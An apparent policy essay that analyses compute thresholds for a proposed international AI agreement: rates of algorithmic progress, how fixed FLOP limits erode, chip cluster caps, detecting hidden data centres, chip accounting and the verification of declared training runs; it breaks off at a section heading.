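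A limit meant to prevent any advance can be set without knowing where the danger begins. Inspectors only have to estimate, from smaller runs, how much compute the best permitted methods need to match the best existing model. DeepSeek's V4-Flash roughly equalled the leading American models of late 2025 on reasoning tasks, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training. A limit meant to keep new models below that level of reasoning would have to be lower than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could be somewhat higher if the aim were to keep them below the stronger models of December 2026.

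This second aim leaves less room for error. If a new method doubles efficiency, a limit set just below the frontier fails at once, while a thousandfold margin below ASI shrinks only to five-hundredfold. Someone worried about jobs would also want a much lower limit on further training of existing models, because an employer could replace its bookkeepers with an existing model given some extra training in bookkeeping.

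MIRI would keep new models below the frontier only as a precaution, so it could accept a higher limit if it had a trustworthy estimate of the level at which models become dangerous. That estimate would not make a higher limit acceptable to someone who wants to protect jobs.

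## How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2027 will be better than one trained with the same amount in 2025, thanks to better model designs, training procedures and data. This algorithmic progress raises the capability that a fixed limit permits, so negotiators need to know how fast it is. Most estimates put it between twofold and sixfold a year, but a few are far higher.

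### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers express an algorithmic improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^23, the gain is tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with C / f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old one with C FLOP. This allows the gain to be larger for big training runs than for small ones.

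The rate that MIRI cites, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. His team fitted a curve to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, with loss depending on a model's size, training text and date. They attributed the effect of the date to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.83 each year. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of progress.

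Much of what developers have improved since then does not show up in loss. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that efficiency rose about 4.5x a year on practical tasks such as programming, but less than 3x when measured by loss alone.

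Ho and a partly different team later measured progress by benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared because other models were tested on both. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

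To turn this into a rate of algorithmic progress, the researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which uses the same approach, does this with a statistical analysis of capability and training compute across frontier models. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate at about 6x a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
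|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1x | 6.2 |
| Ho's 2024 study | Loss, from published models | 2.8x | 4.4 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | Practical tasks | 4.5x | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6x | 2.6 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x, which covers all four. The higher figures seem more relevant to a treaty, because negotiators care about what models can do rather than about loss for its own sake. But some of the gain on benchmarks comes from letting models think for longer, which uses compute that a training limit doesn't count.

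### Matching an old model and building a better one

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that newer data showed a trend "much faster" than 3x a year and that details would follow. The next month Aaron Scher, the first author of its draft agreement, posted a rough analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall by as much as 60x a year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in less than 14 months.

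Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible, often knows roughly how someone reached it, and can train on the existing model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind the American frontier, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages.

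Ho and colleagues measured this kind of progress by comparing models directly, and got rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They consider the method unreliable. If one company trained its model badly, the next company's model can look far more efficient by comparison.

For a treaty that aims to keep new models below the existing frontier, the faster rate, for matching old models, is the relevant one. Old frontier models would stay in use, and developers could train new models to imitate them. For preventing ASI, the slower rate is probably the better guide, because no superintelligence exists yet to copy. If somebody built one outside the agreement, the compute needed to build another could fall very quickly.

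### Gains that depend on scale

A compute limit might also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements work much better in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of three kinds: a modern transformer, a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, a design that transformers replaced. None had more than 29 million parameters.

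Removing the four improvements cost about the same factor at every size. The LSTM, however, fell further behind as the models got better. It needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the trend gives a total gain since 2012 of about 3,360x:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with transformers
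- 3.7x from a better balance between parameters and text
- 2.6x from everything else they included

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms might be only 20x. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from companies spending more and more on one very good idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

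This helps a treaty only to a limited extent. The monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP is close to the budget at which the gain reaches 3,360x, so runs at either of MIRI's levels already get most of the benefit of the transformer. A cap at 10^24 would still prevent the additional gains from larger runs. It would also make some discoveries harder, because an idea that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small test.

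The evidence has gaps. The 3,360x estimate extrapolates a trend from models of 29 million parameters to models of around 10 billion. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, which is probably an important source of recent progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, compares three families of models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and finds a gain of more than 10x on a test of common sense without distillation or synthetic data. It also attributes a gain of about 2x to a new optimiser, Muon. Negotiators should therefore not count on a compute cap to stop progress.

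### What a fixed limit permits over time

To hold capability constant, a limit has to fall as methods improve:

L(t) = L0 / g^t

If the limit stays at L0 FLOP and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the limit can achieve as much as L0 × g^t FLOP would have with the original methods. The table shows this for both of MIRI's thresholds. The last column shows how low the strict threshold would have to be to permit only what 10^24 FLOP permitted at the start.

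| Gain per year | Years | 10^22 FLOP is worth | 10^24 FLOP is worth | Limit needed to replace 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 3x | 2 | 9 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3x | 5 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 6x | 1 | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 2 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 6x | 5 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

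The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. Training methods become 100 times as efficient in about 4.2 years if efficiency grows 3x a year, and in about 2.6 years if it grows 6x a year. After that, anyone could use just under 10^22 FLOP, without telling the authorities, to train a model that would have needed 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. To offset five years of growth at 6x a year, the strict threshold would have to be so low that a single H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s would reach it in a day and a half.

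These rates describe a world without restrictions on research, so they apply in full only until the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years from November 2025. If the agreement took effect in November 2027, a strict threshold as demanding as MIRI's would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 3x a year or 2.8 × 10^22 at 6x. MIRI expected models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable by then, perhaps much more, and chose a low number partly for that reason. But it is still betting that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for ASI with methods that nobody has seen yet.

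Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the number of FLOP a dollar buys grows about 1.3x a year. If algorithmic efficiency also improves 3x a year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, or 7.8 if efficiency improves 6x. The paper concludes that inspectors must either monitor a growing amount of computing or monitor a great deal from the start.

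### What models near each level can do

Few developers publish benchmark results for new models trained with only 10^22 FLOP, so the best examples are a few years old. Microsoft's Phi-2, from December 2023, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It scored about 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while GPT-3 had scored 44% with several times the compute. A larger model generated part of Phi-2's training text.

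By the drift formula, a training run of 10^22 FLOP in 2026 is roughly equivalent to one of 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, if algorithms improve 3x a year. If they improve 6x a year, it is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower figure is between the training compute of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the higher one is close to GPT-4's. A model like that could be a useful assistant, but GPT-4 was far from able to do AI research by itself.

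Models near the strict threshold are much stronger. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, scored about 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, in its developer's tests. Seven months later, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reached 80% with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller gpt-oss-20B matched R1's 72% with roughly a tenth of the larger model's chip time, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could approve a run of that size under the MIRI draft. One test is weak evidence of general ability, and small models usually know fewer facts, but the result shows how much reasoning ability a model trained within the monitored band can have.

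By 2026, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training was enough to produce DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which roughly equals GPT-5.2 in reasoning. A run of 10^24 FLOP could match it once training methods become 2.5x more efficient, which takes ten months if efficiency improves 3x a year and six months if it improves 6x a year. An agreement that took effect in late 2027 would therefore probably allow new models about as good at reasoning as GPT-5.2. Those models would still be far below the best models of December 2026, which have proved famous mathematical conjectures.

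### Why frontier FLOP is a poor guide

Several proposals, including Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, base their limits on the largest training runs of the day. This works only if more capable models keep taking more compute to train.

At Anthropic, the link between training compute and capability has become weak. In early 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were still below that level. Meanwhile, the company's best public model rose from 140.5 to 179.4 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The very best models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic says some models below that level also advanced the frontier.

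Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. Companies still need huge numbers of chips for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But a rule about single training runs doesn't limit the chips that a company uses to find better methods.

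His colleague Sam McCandlish thinks regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as training compute. As IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that laws on large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most of them.

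The disclosure means that some frontier models took less than 100 times the compute that MIRI's draft permits, while Grok 4 took 500 times. If outsiders could use Anthropic's methods, lawful runs would catch up with such a model within 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, or 2.6 years at 6x. A limit just below the largest known run would work less well, since an efficient company could overtake all its competitors while using far less compute than the limit allows.

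### Signs that progress is speeding up

The estimates of 3x and 6x rely on data from before 2026, and progress has probably sped up since. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR reviewed internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's uncertainty range for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3x (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

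If capability grows twice as fast and compute doesn't explain the difference, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is at least squared, because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. A gain of 3x a year becomes 9x, and 6x becomes 36x. The hundredfold gap between the thresholds would then close in about 2.1 or 1.3 years, respectively. This calculation covers one company, and METR warns that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Still, negotiators would be unwise to treat 3x as a cautious assumption.

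OpenAI's pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is weaker evidence of better methods, because a company can also lower its loss by training bigger models. OpenAI's scores on the capability index have not accelerated nearly as much.

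### Whether research restrictions could hold

The MIRI draft is meant to keep g close to 1, the value at which methods stop improving, by restricting research that advances towards ASI or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means, in addition to the list of approved techniques for monitored runs. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, although the ban could eventually cover more areas.

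Governments could probably stop the most visible part of this research. A few companies employ many of the leading researchers and own most of the chips, and they could not openly test new methods on thousands of chips. If important ideas can be found only through large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, stopping those experiments would prevent some discoveries. Stopping the leading companies would also slow their followers, who now learn from American companies' published papers, finished models and gossip.

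Small experiments are much harder to stop. An improvement that works equally well at every size can be found on a home computer, and most of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth less than 2x each. Several such improvements together matter, but their gains may not fully multiply. On small models, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, gave 7.9x in combination, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying their separate gains. A few people working in secret could find some of these improvements and easily pass them on, since a new method may be only a few lines of code.

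AI systems make enforcement even harder. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and METR's findings suggest that the best ones already do a lot of useful research. Interviews and whistleblowers work because many people on a research team might talk. These methods would be much less useful against one person with a hundred copies of a model, so inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for.

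One way to do that is to audit where the computing goes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its work and the chip-hours it takes, so that auditors can see what share of the computing goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that simple logs would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

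An error of 6% is small enough for the intended purpose, which is to show that a company has slowed down, but too large for enforcing a ban. For a company with a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could do 10^24 FLOP in under five hours at full speed. MIRI's inspectors might get a smaller error because they would have more access than ordinary auditors.

Some other plans would not restrict research. backslashN describes Plan A, which would let companies publish their algorithmic progress because authorities would monitor every cluster large enough to use it. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner, and backslashN fears this may happen soon. That is a good reason to restrict research as well as compute, even if some research evades the restrictions.

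### If restrictions only slow progress

Even imperfect restrictions would slow algorithmic progress. If they slow it to a fraction p of its former pace, the yearly gain falls from g to g^p, and methods take 1/p times as long to improve by any given factor. The table shows how long a hundredfold gain would then take.

| Pace of progress | At 3x without restrictions | At 6x without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
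| Full speed | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Half speed | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
| A fifth | 21 years | 13 years |
| A tenth | 42 years | 26 years |

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. For the hundredfold gain to take 20 years, restrictions would have to eliminate 79% of progress if the unrestricted rate is 3x per year, and 87% if it is 6x. That seems possible if most progress depends on large companies and large experiments, but much less likely if AI systems running on scattered chips can do most of the research.

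Research restrictions that only partly succeed would also make progress harder to track. Developers publish many of their results when research is unrestricted, so governments have a fair idea of how far methods have come. Research that continued despite restrictions would mostly be secret, and the authorities might see only the progress that appears in declared runs. They would then have to lower the limit on weaker evidence or leave a larger safety margin from the start.

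### Changing the thresholds

The draft allows the coalition to immediately change a threshold for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree to keep the change. Even at 6x a year, methods improve by only about 16% in thirty days, so the emergency power would be most useful after a sudden discovery, such as a published method that makes training ten times as efficient.

The difficult part comes after the thirty days, when either the United States or China can block a lower limit. The evidence would usually be uncertain, and a country whose companies had planned training runs just under the old limit would have a reason to doubt it. If the Council cannot agree, the old limit returns, even though it permits more capability than it did when both governments accepted it.

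Negotiators could reverse that default by writing a schedule into the agreement. The strict threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless both members agreed to keep it where it was. Evidence that research restrictions were working would then be a reason to stop the reductions, and a deadlock would make the limit stricter instead of weaker. Companies could also plan for the cuts years in advance.

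Scheduled cuts to the limit could not continue indefinitely. If the strict threshold fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years and leave no monitored band. Further cuts would ban runs that 16 H100s can finish in less than a week, at sites that inspectors would struggle to find. Lowering the limit can therefore offset a few years of algorithmic progress at most, and after that the agreement would depend on its research restrictions.

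## Which levels can be monitored

Lowering the limit to keep pace with better algorithms makes it harder to enforce. A smaller run needs fewer chips and ends sooner, so inspectors have less to look for and less time to find it. More people could also break the rule. Very few organisations could secretly assemble 100,000 H100s, but 100 cost about $3 million at 2025 prices and fit in a shipping container.

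### How long a prohibited run takes

The running time depends on three numbers:

t = C / (n × s)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips and s is the speed each chip sustains, in FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 then does about 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives these times:

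| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |

DeepSeek's chips averaged about a third of this speed when training V3, so real runs could take about three times as long.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes almost four months even on 10,000 chips, which gives an intelligence agency time to follow up a tip. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 12 days on 1,000 chips, so if an agency took three weeks to confirm its suspicions, the model would already be finished.

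Once a dangerous model has been trained, it may be too late to contain it. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model is easy to copy and that the largest downloadable ones take up only about a terabyte. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing one.

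### The cap of 16 chips

Inspectors cannot count the FLOP in a training run they don't know about, but they can look for groups of chips, so the draft adds a cluster cap. Any group of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one group if they are in one place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one job. Someone with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare them, and might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

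To choose a cap, negotiators need the strict threshold C and the shortest time T that they want a prohibited run on undeclared chips to take:

n = C / (s × T)

If the threshold C is 10^24 FLOP and the delay T is two years, the cap n is 16 undeclared chips. For the same delay, the cap would be 160 chips at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and one or two at 10^23, so it has to change in proportion to the threshold. If training became three times as efficient and the coalition cut the strict threshold to match, it would also have to cut the cap to about five chips.

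Scher and colleagues had other reasons for choosing a cap of 16 H100s. They think models trained on that many chips in a realistic time would probably pose little risk, as long as the research restrictions hold. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals owned that many, and a few old games consoles would not put anyone over the cap. They also expected a lower cap to be increasingly hard to enforce, but they acknowledge that the coalition may have to reduce it, for example to eight.

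The cap of 16 may already be too low to enforce. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size. It relies partly on the chance that somebody would notice a two-year run, since a run that long would be unprecedented.

The cap also does much less to enforce the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently than the table assumes, but even at a third of the speed, the chips would reach it in only seven months. A small group could therefore break the limit without owning enough chips to attract an inspection.

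Developers can weaken any cluster cap by spreading a training run over many small sites. To counter this, the draft limits each undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

### Where enforcement breaks down first

People who argue about whether governments could enforce a pause often treat it as a yes-or-no question. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post from 2026, suggests that the answer depends on the size of the run, and that every policy has a point at which runs become too small to control. The post announced the paper by Koopmanschap and Barten, which looks for that point. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under inspectors' control, and divide the work into three sub-problems:

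- **Preventing escape:** chips in monitored facilities must not do prohibited work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips must go only to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

Monitored facilities are the easiest to control. If cameras, measurements and inspectors still leave doubt about what the chips are doing, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. A lower limit makes monitoring more expensive because more facilities could exceed it, but it doesn't make the chips in each facility harder to monitor.

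New chips are also fairly easy to control because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. According to an article in Mint, shipping one of ASML's machines takes containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and if that failed, they could stop production. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would have to cover too.

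Koopmanschap and Barten find no size at which chip tracking suddenly stops working, although stealing a few chips in transit is easier than stealing thousands. A secret chip factory is infeasible today. It could become feasible if a violator needed fewer or simpler chips, but the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

As the compute limit falls, detecting hidden chips is the first part of monitoring to fail. Inspectors know where declared chips are and can track new ones from the factory, but to find undeclared chips they have to search the world for a building, which gets smaller and looks more like its neighbours as the limit falls. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared contain more measures for monitoring declared facilities than for finding hidden ones.

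The analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards, and addresses only whether enforcement is technically possible. It does not examine legal obstacles or how the United States could check that China had enforced the rules at home. These omissions mostly make enforcement look easier than it would be.

### What a hidden site looks like

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is often the best clue from above. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what would be visible at data centres of three sizes. The last column below adds the amount of training a site could do in a year, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

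| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | What it resembles | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few other buildings of its size | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of small businesses | 3 × 10^24 |

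The largest of these sites, with 10,000 H100s, stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips has no cooling towers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses the same kind of cooling as 43% of American commercial buildings.

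Electricity records have the same problem. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most buildings, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some drawing as much as 500 MW, so a steady load of 10 MW doesn't prove that someone is training AI. Worldwide there are roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors might be able to visit every data centre above 10 MW. Covering those above 0.1 MW would be much harder, partly because inspectors would also have to rule out refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges, which have similar electricity records.

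Other methods help only in special cases. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Outsiders can't intercept the heavy network traffic of a training run because it stays inside the building. Seismic sensors could detect vibration from underground cooling equipment, but only if someone already knew where to put them.

The evidence for a detection limit of 10 MW is weak. It comes mainly from one open-source project by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may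 be able to find smaller sites.

Other public work mostly deals with much bigger sites. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings with no clear visual signature. It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who doubt that images can reveal the number or type of chips at a site. According to the study, satellites can't see chips, but they can show construction progress and give a broad estimate of capacity.

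Epoch AI, which maps data centres from news reports, permits and satellite images, has estimated the capacity of some sites near the 10 MW line. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes one with about 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 MW of computing equipment, but its builders did not try to hide it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to find, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing power.

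Better chips will make a site that uses a given amount of electricity more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and would support 23,000 in 2028. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient chips partly for this reason, but it couldn't undo improvements made before it took effect.

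### Deliberate concealment

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government trying to hide a training site could put its chips underground or inside a factory, generate its own electricity, dampen the vibration and disconnect the training computers from the internet. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

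The number of missing chips gives another rough upper bound. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, but Epoch AI hasn't identified their owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably doing ordinary work for owners who never announced the purchase. But a secret project would need only a tiny fraction of them, since 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

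Satellites alone could therefore support only a high limit. If inspectors could find every site above 10,000 H100s but none below, a hidden site could still do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, about as much as some of the largest known training runs. With good concealment, the figure could be ten times higher. To make sure nobody secretly reached 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to rule out every hidden group of more than about 32 chips. Satellites can't do that, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to depend mainly on knowing who has the chips.

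### Chip records and declarations

Under the draft, each government has 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the cap. It must list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. The other side can check the list against sales records, interview technicians, pay whistleblowers and ask to inspect a suspicious building, though the burden of false alarms limits how often it can request inspections.

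A site of 1,000 chips is easier to trace through its spending than through its heat. The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price. Interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian points out that a business that spends $10 million on computers will certainly tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. A company that had bought 1,000 H100s before the agreement would therefore find it hard to deny the purchase.

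Smuggled chips may have no such records, and a government can falsify its own. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, or refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. Finding an unlicensed private cluster is ordinary police work for a government that wants to comply. The greatest danger to the agreement is a government that reports its companies' chips accurately but omits its own.

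Accounting for nearly all the chips would also not be enough, since the absolute number missing is what matters. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would still be missing. If those were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^26 FLOP in two months.

If governments track every new chip, hidden capacity can't grow after the agreement begins. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the danger from old hidden chips should then shrink, unless secret improvements in algorithms make up for the losses. A count of chips is therefore much more useful if governments start it before they have negotiated a limit. Barnett recommends that they find existing stockpiles now, require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres instead of owning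 chips. He considers these precautions cheap, because chips that have spread to thousands of small owners may be impossible to collect.

Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged count instead of a single deadline. Governments could declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 within another 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would suit intelligence agencies, which can check the big sites first, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat longer to split up a large cluster and hide the pieces.

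### Checking a declared run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that a run stays within its approved FLOP total. The simplest way is to measure how long the chips run and how much electricity they use. Say a company declares a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. The training should take about six days and, at roughly one kilowatt per chip including cooling, use 140 megawatt-hours. If the company secretly continued to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips would run for more than three weeks and use 560 megawatt-hours. An inspector with a power meter and a camera on the racks would notice the extra time and electricity.

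The same meter is less useful in a large data centre that also runs finished models for customers, because the company could claim that the extra electricity went to serving them. Inspectors can also look at network traffic, since with the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run one. Or they can require slower cables that make large-scale training impractical.

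Inspectors can also repeat part of the work. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, so that the operator can't rewrite it later. Inspectors then pick some entries at random, rerun those computations on computers they trust, and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes collecting the evidence by tapping the network and checking it on isolated machines, so that the operator's secrets don't leak.

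Random checks are powerful even when inspectors repeat very little of the work. If a share f of the entries is false, the chance that m random checks hit at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 1% of the computing equals 100 chips, which would need 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Spreading the 300 checks over that period would take fewer than three a day and would probably expose the cheating before the run ended. This assumes that a false entry always fails the check and that the record covers everything the chips did. To support the second assumption, the working paper adds an accounting of resources, which should reveal chip time missing from the record.

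The monitoring tools are not ready for use against a determined state, and Fithian expects them to take some time to become reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take another two to five years to develop security features built into chips that are strong enough to resist a government that fears being caught. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and any chips they couldn't verify would have to be switched off. That would work, but the chips' owners would lose the income from running existing models.

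Military and intelligence sites are even harder to monitor. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and relies more on automated checks there. Neither superpower would be likely to sign without this concession, but it means physical inspection would be lightest at some of the places where a government could most easily run a secret project.

### How much enforceability should count

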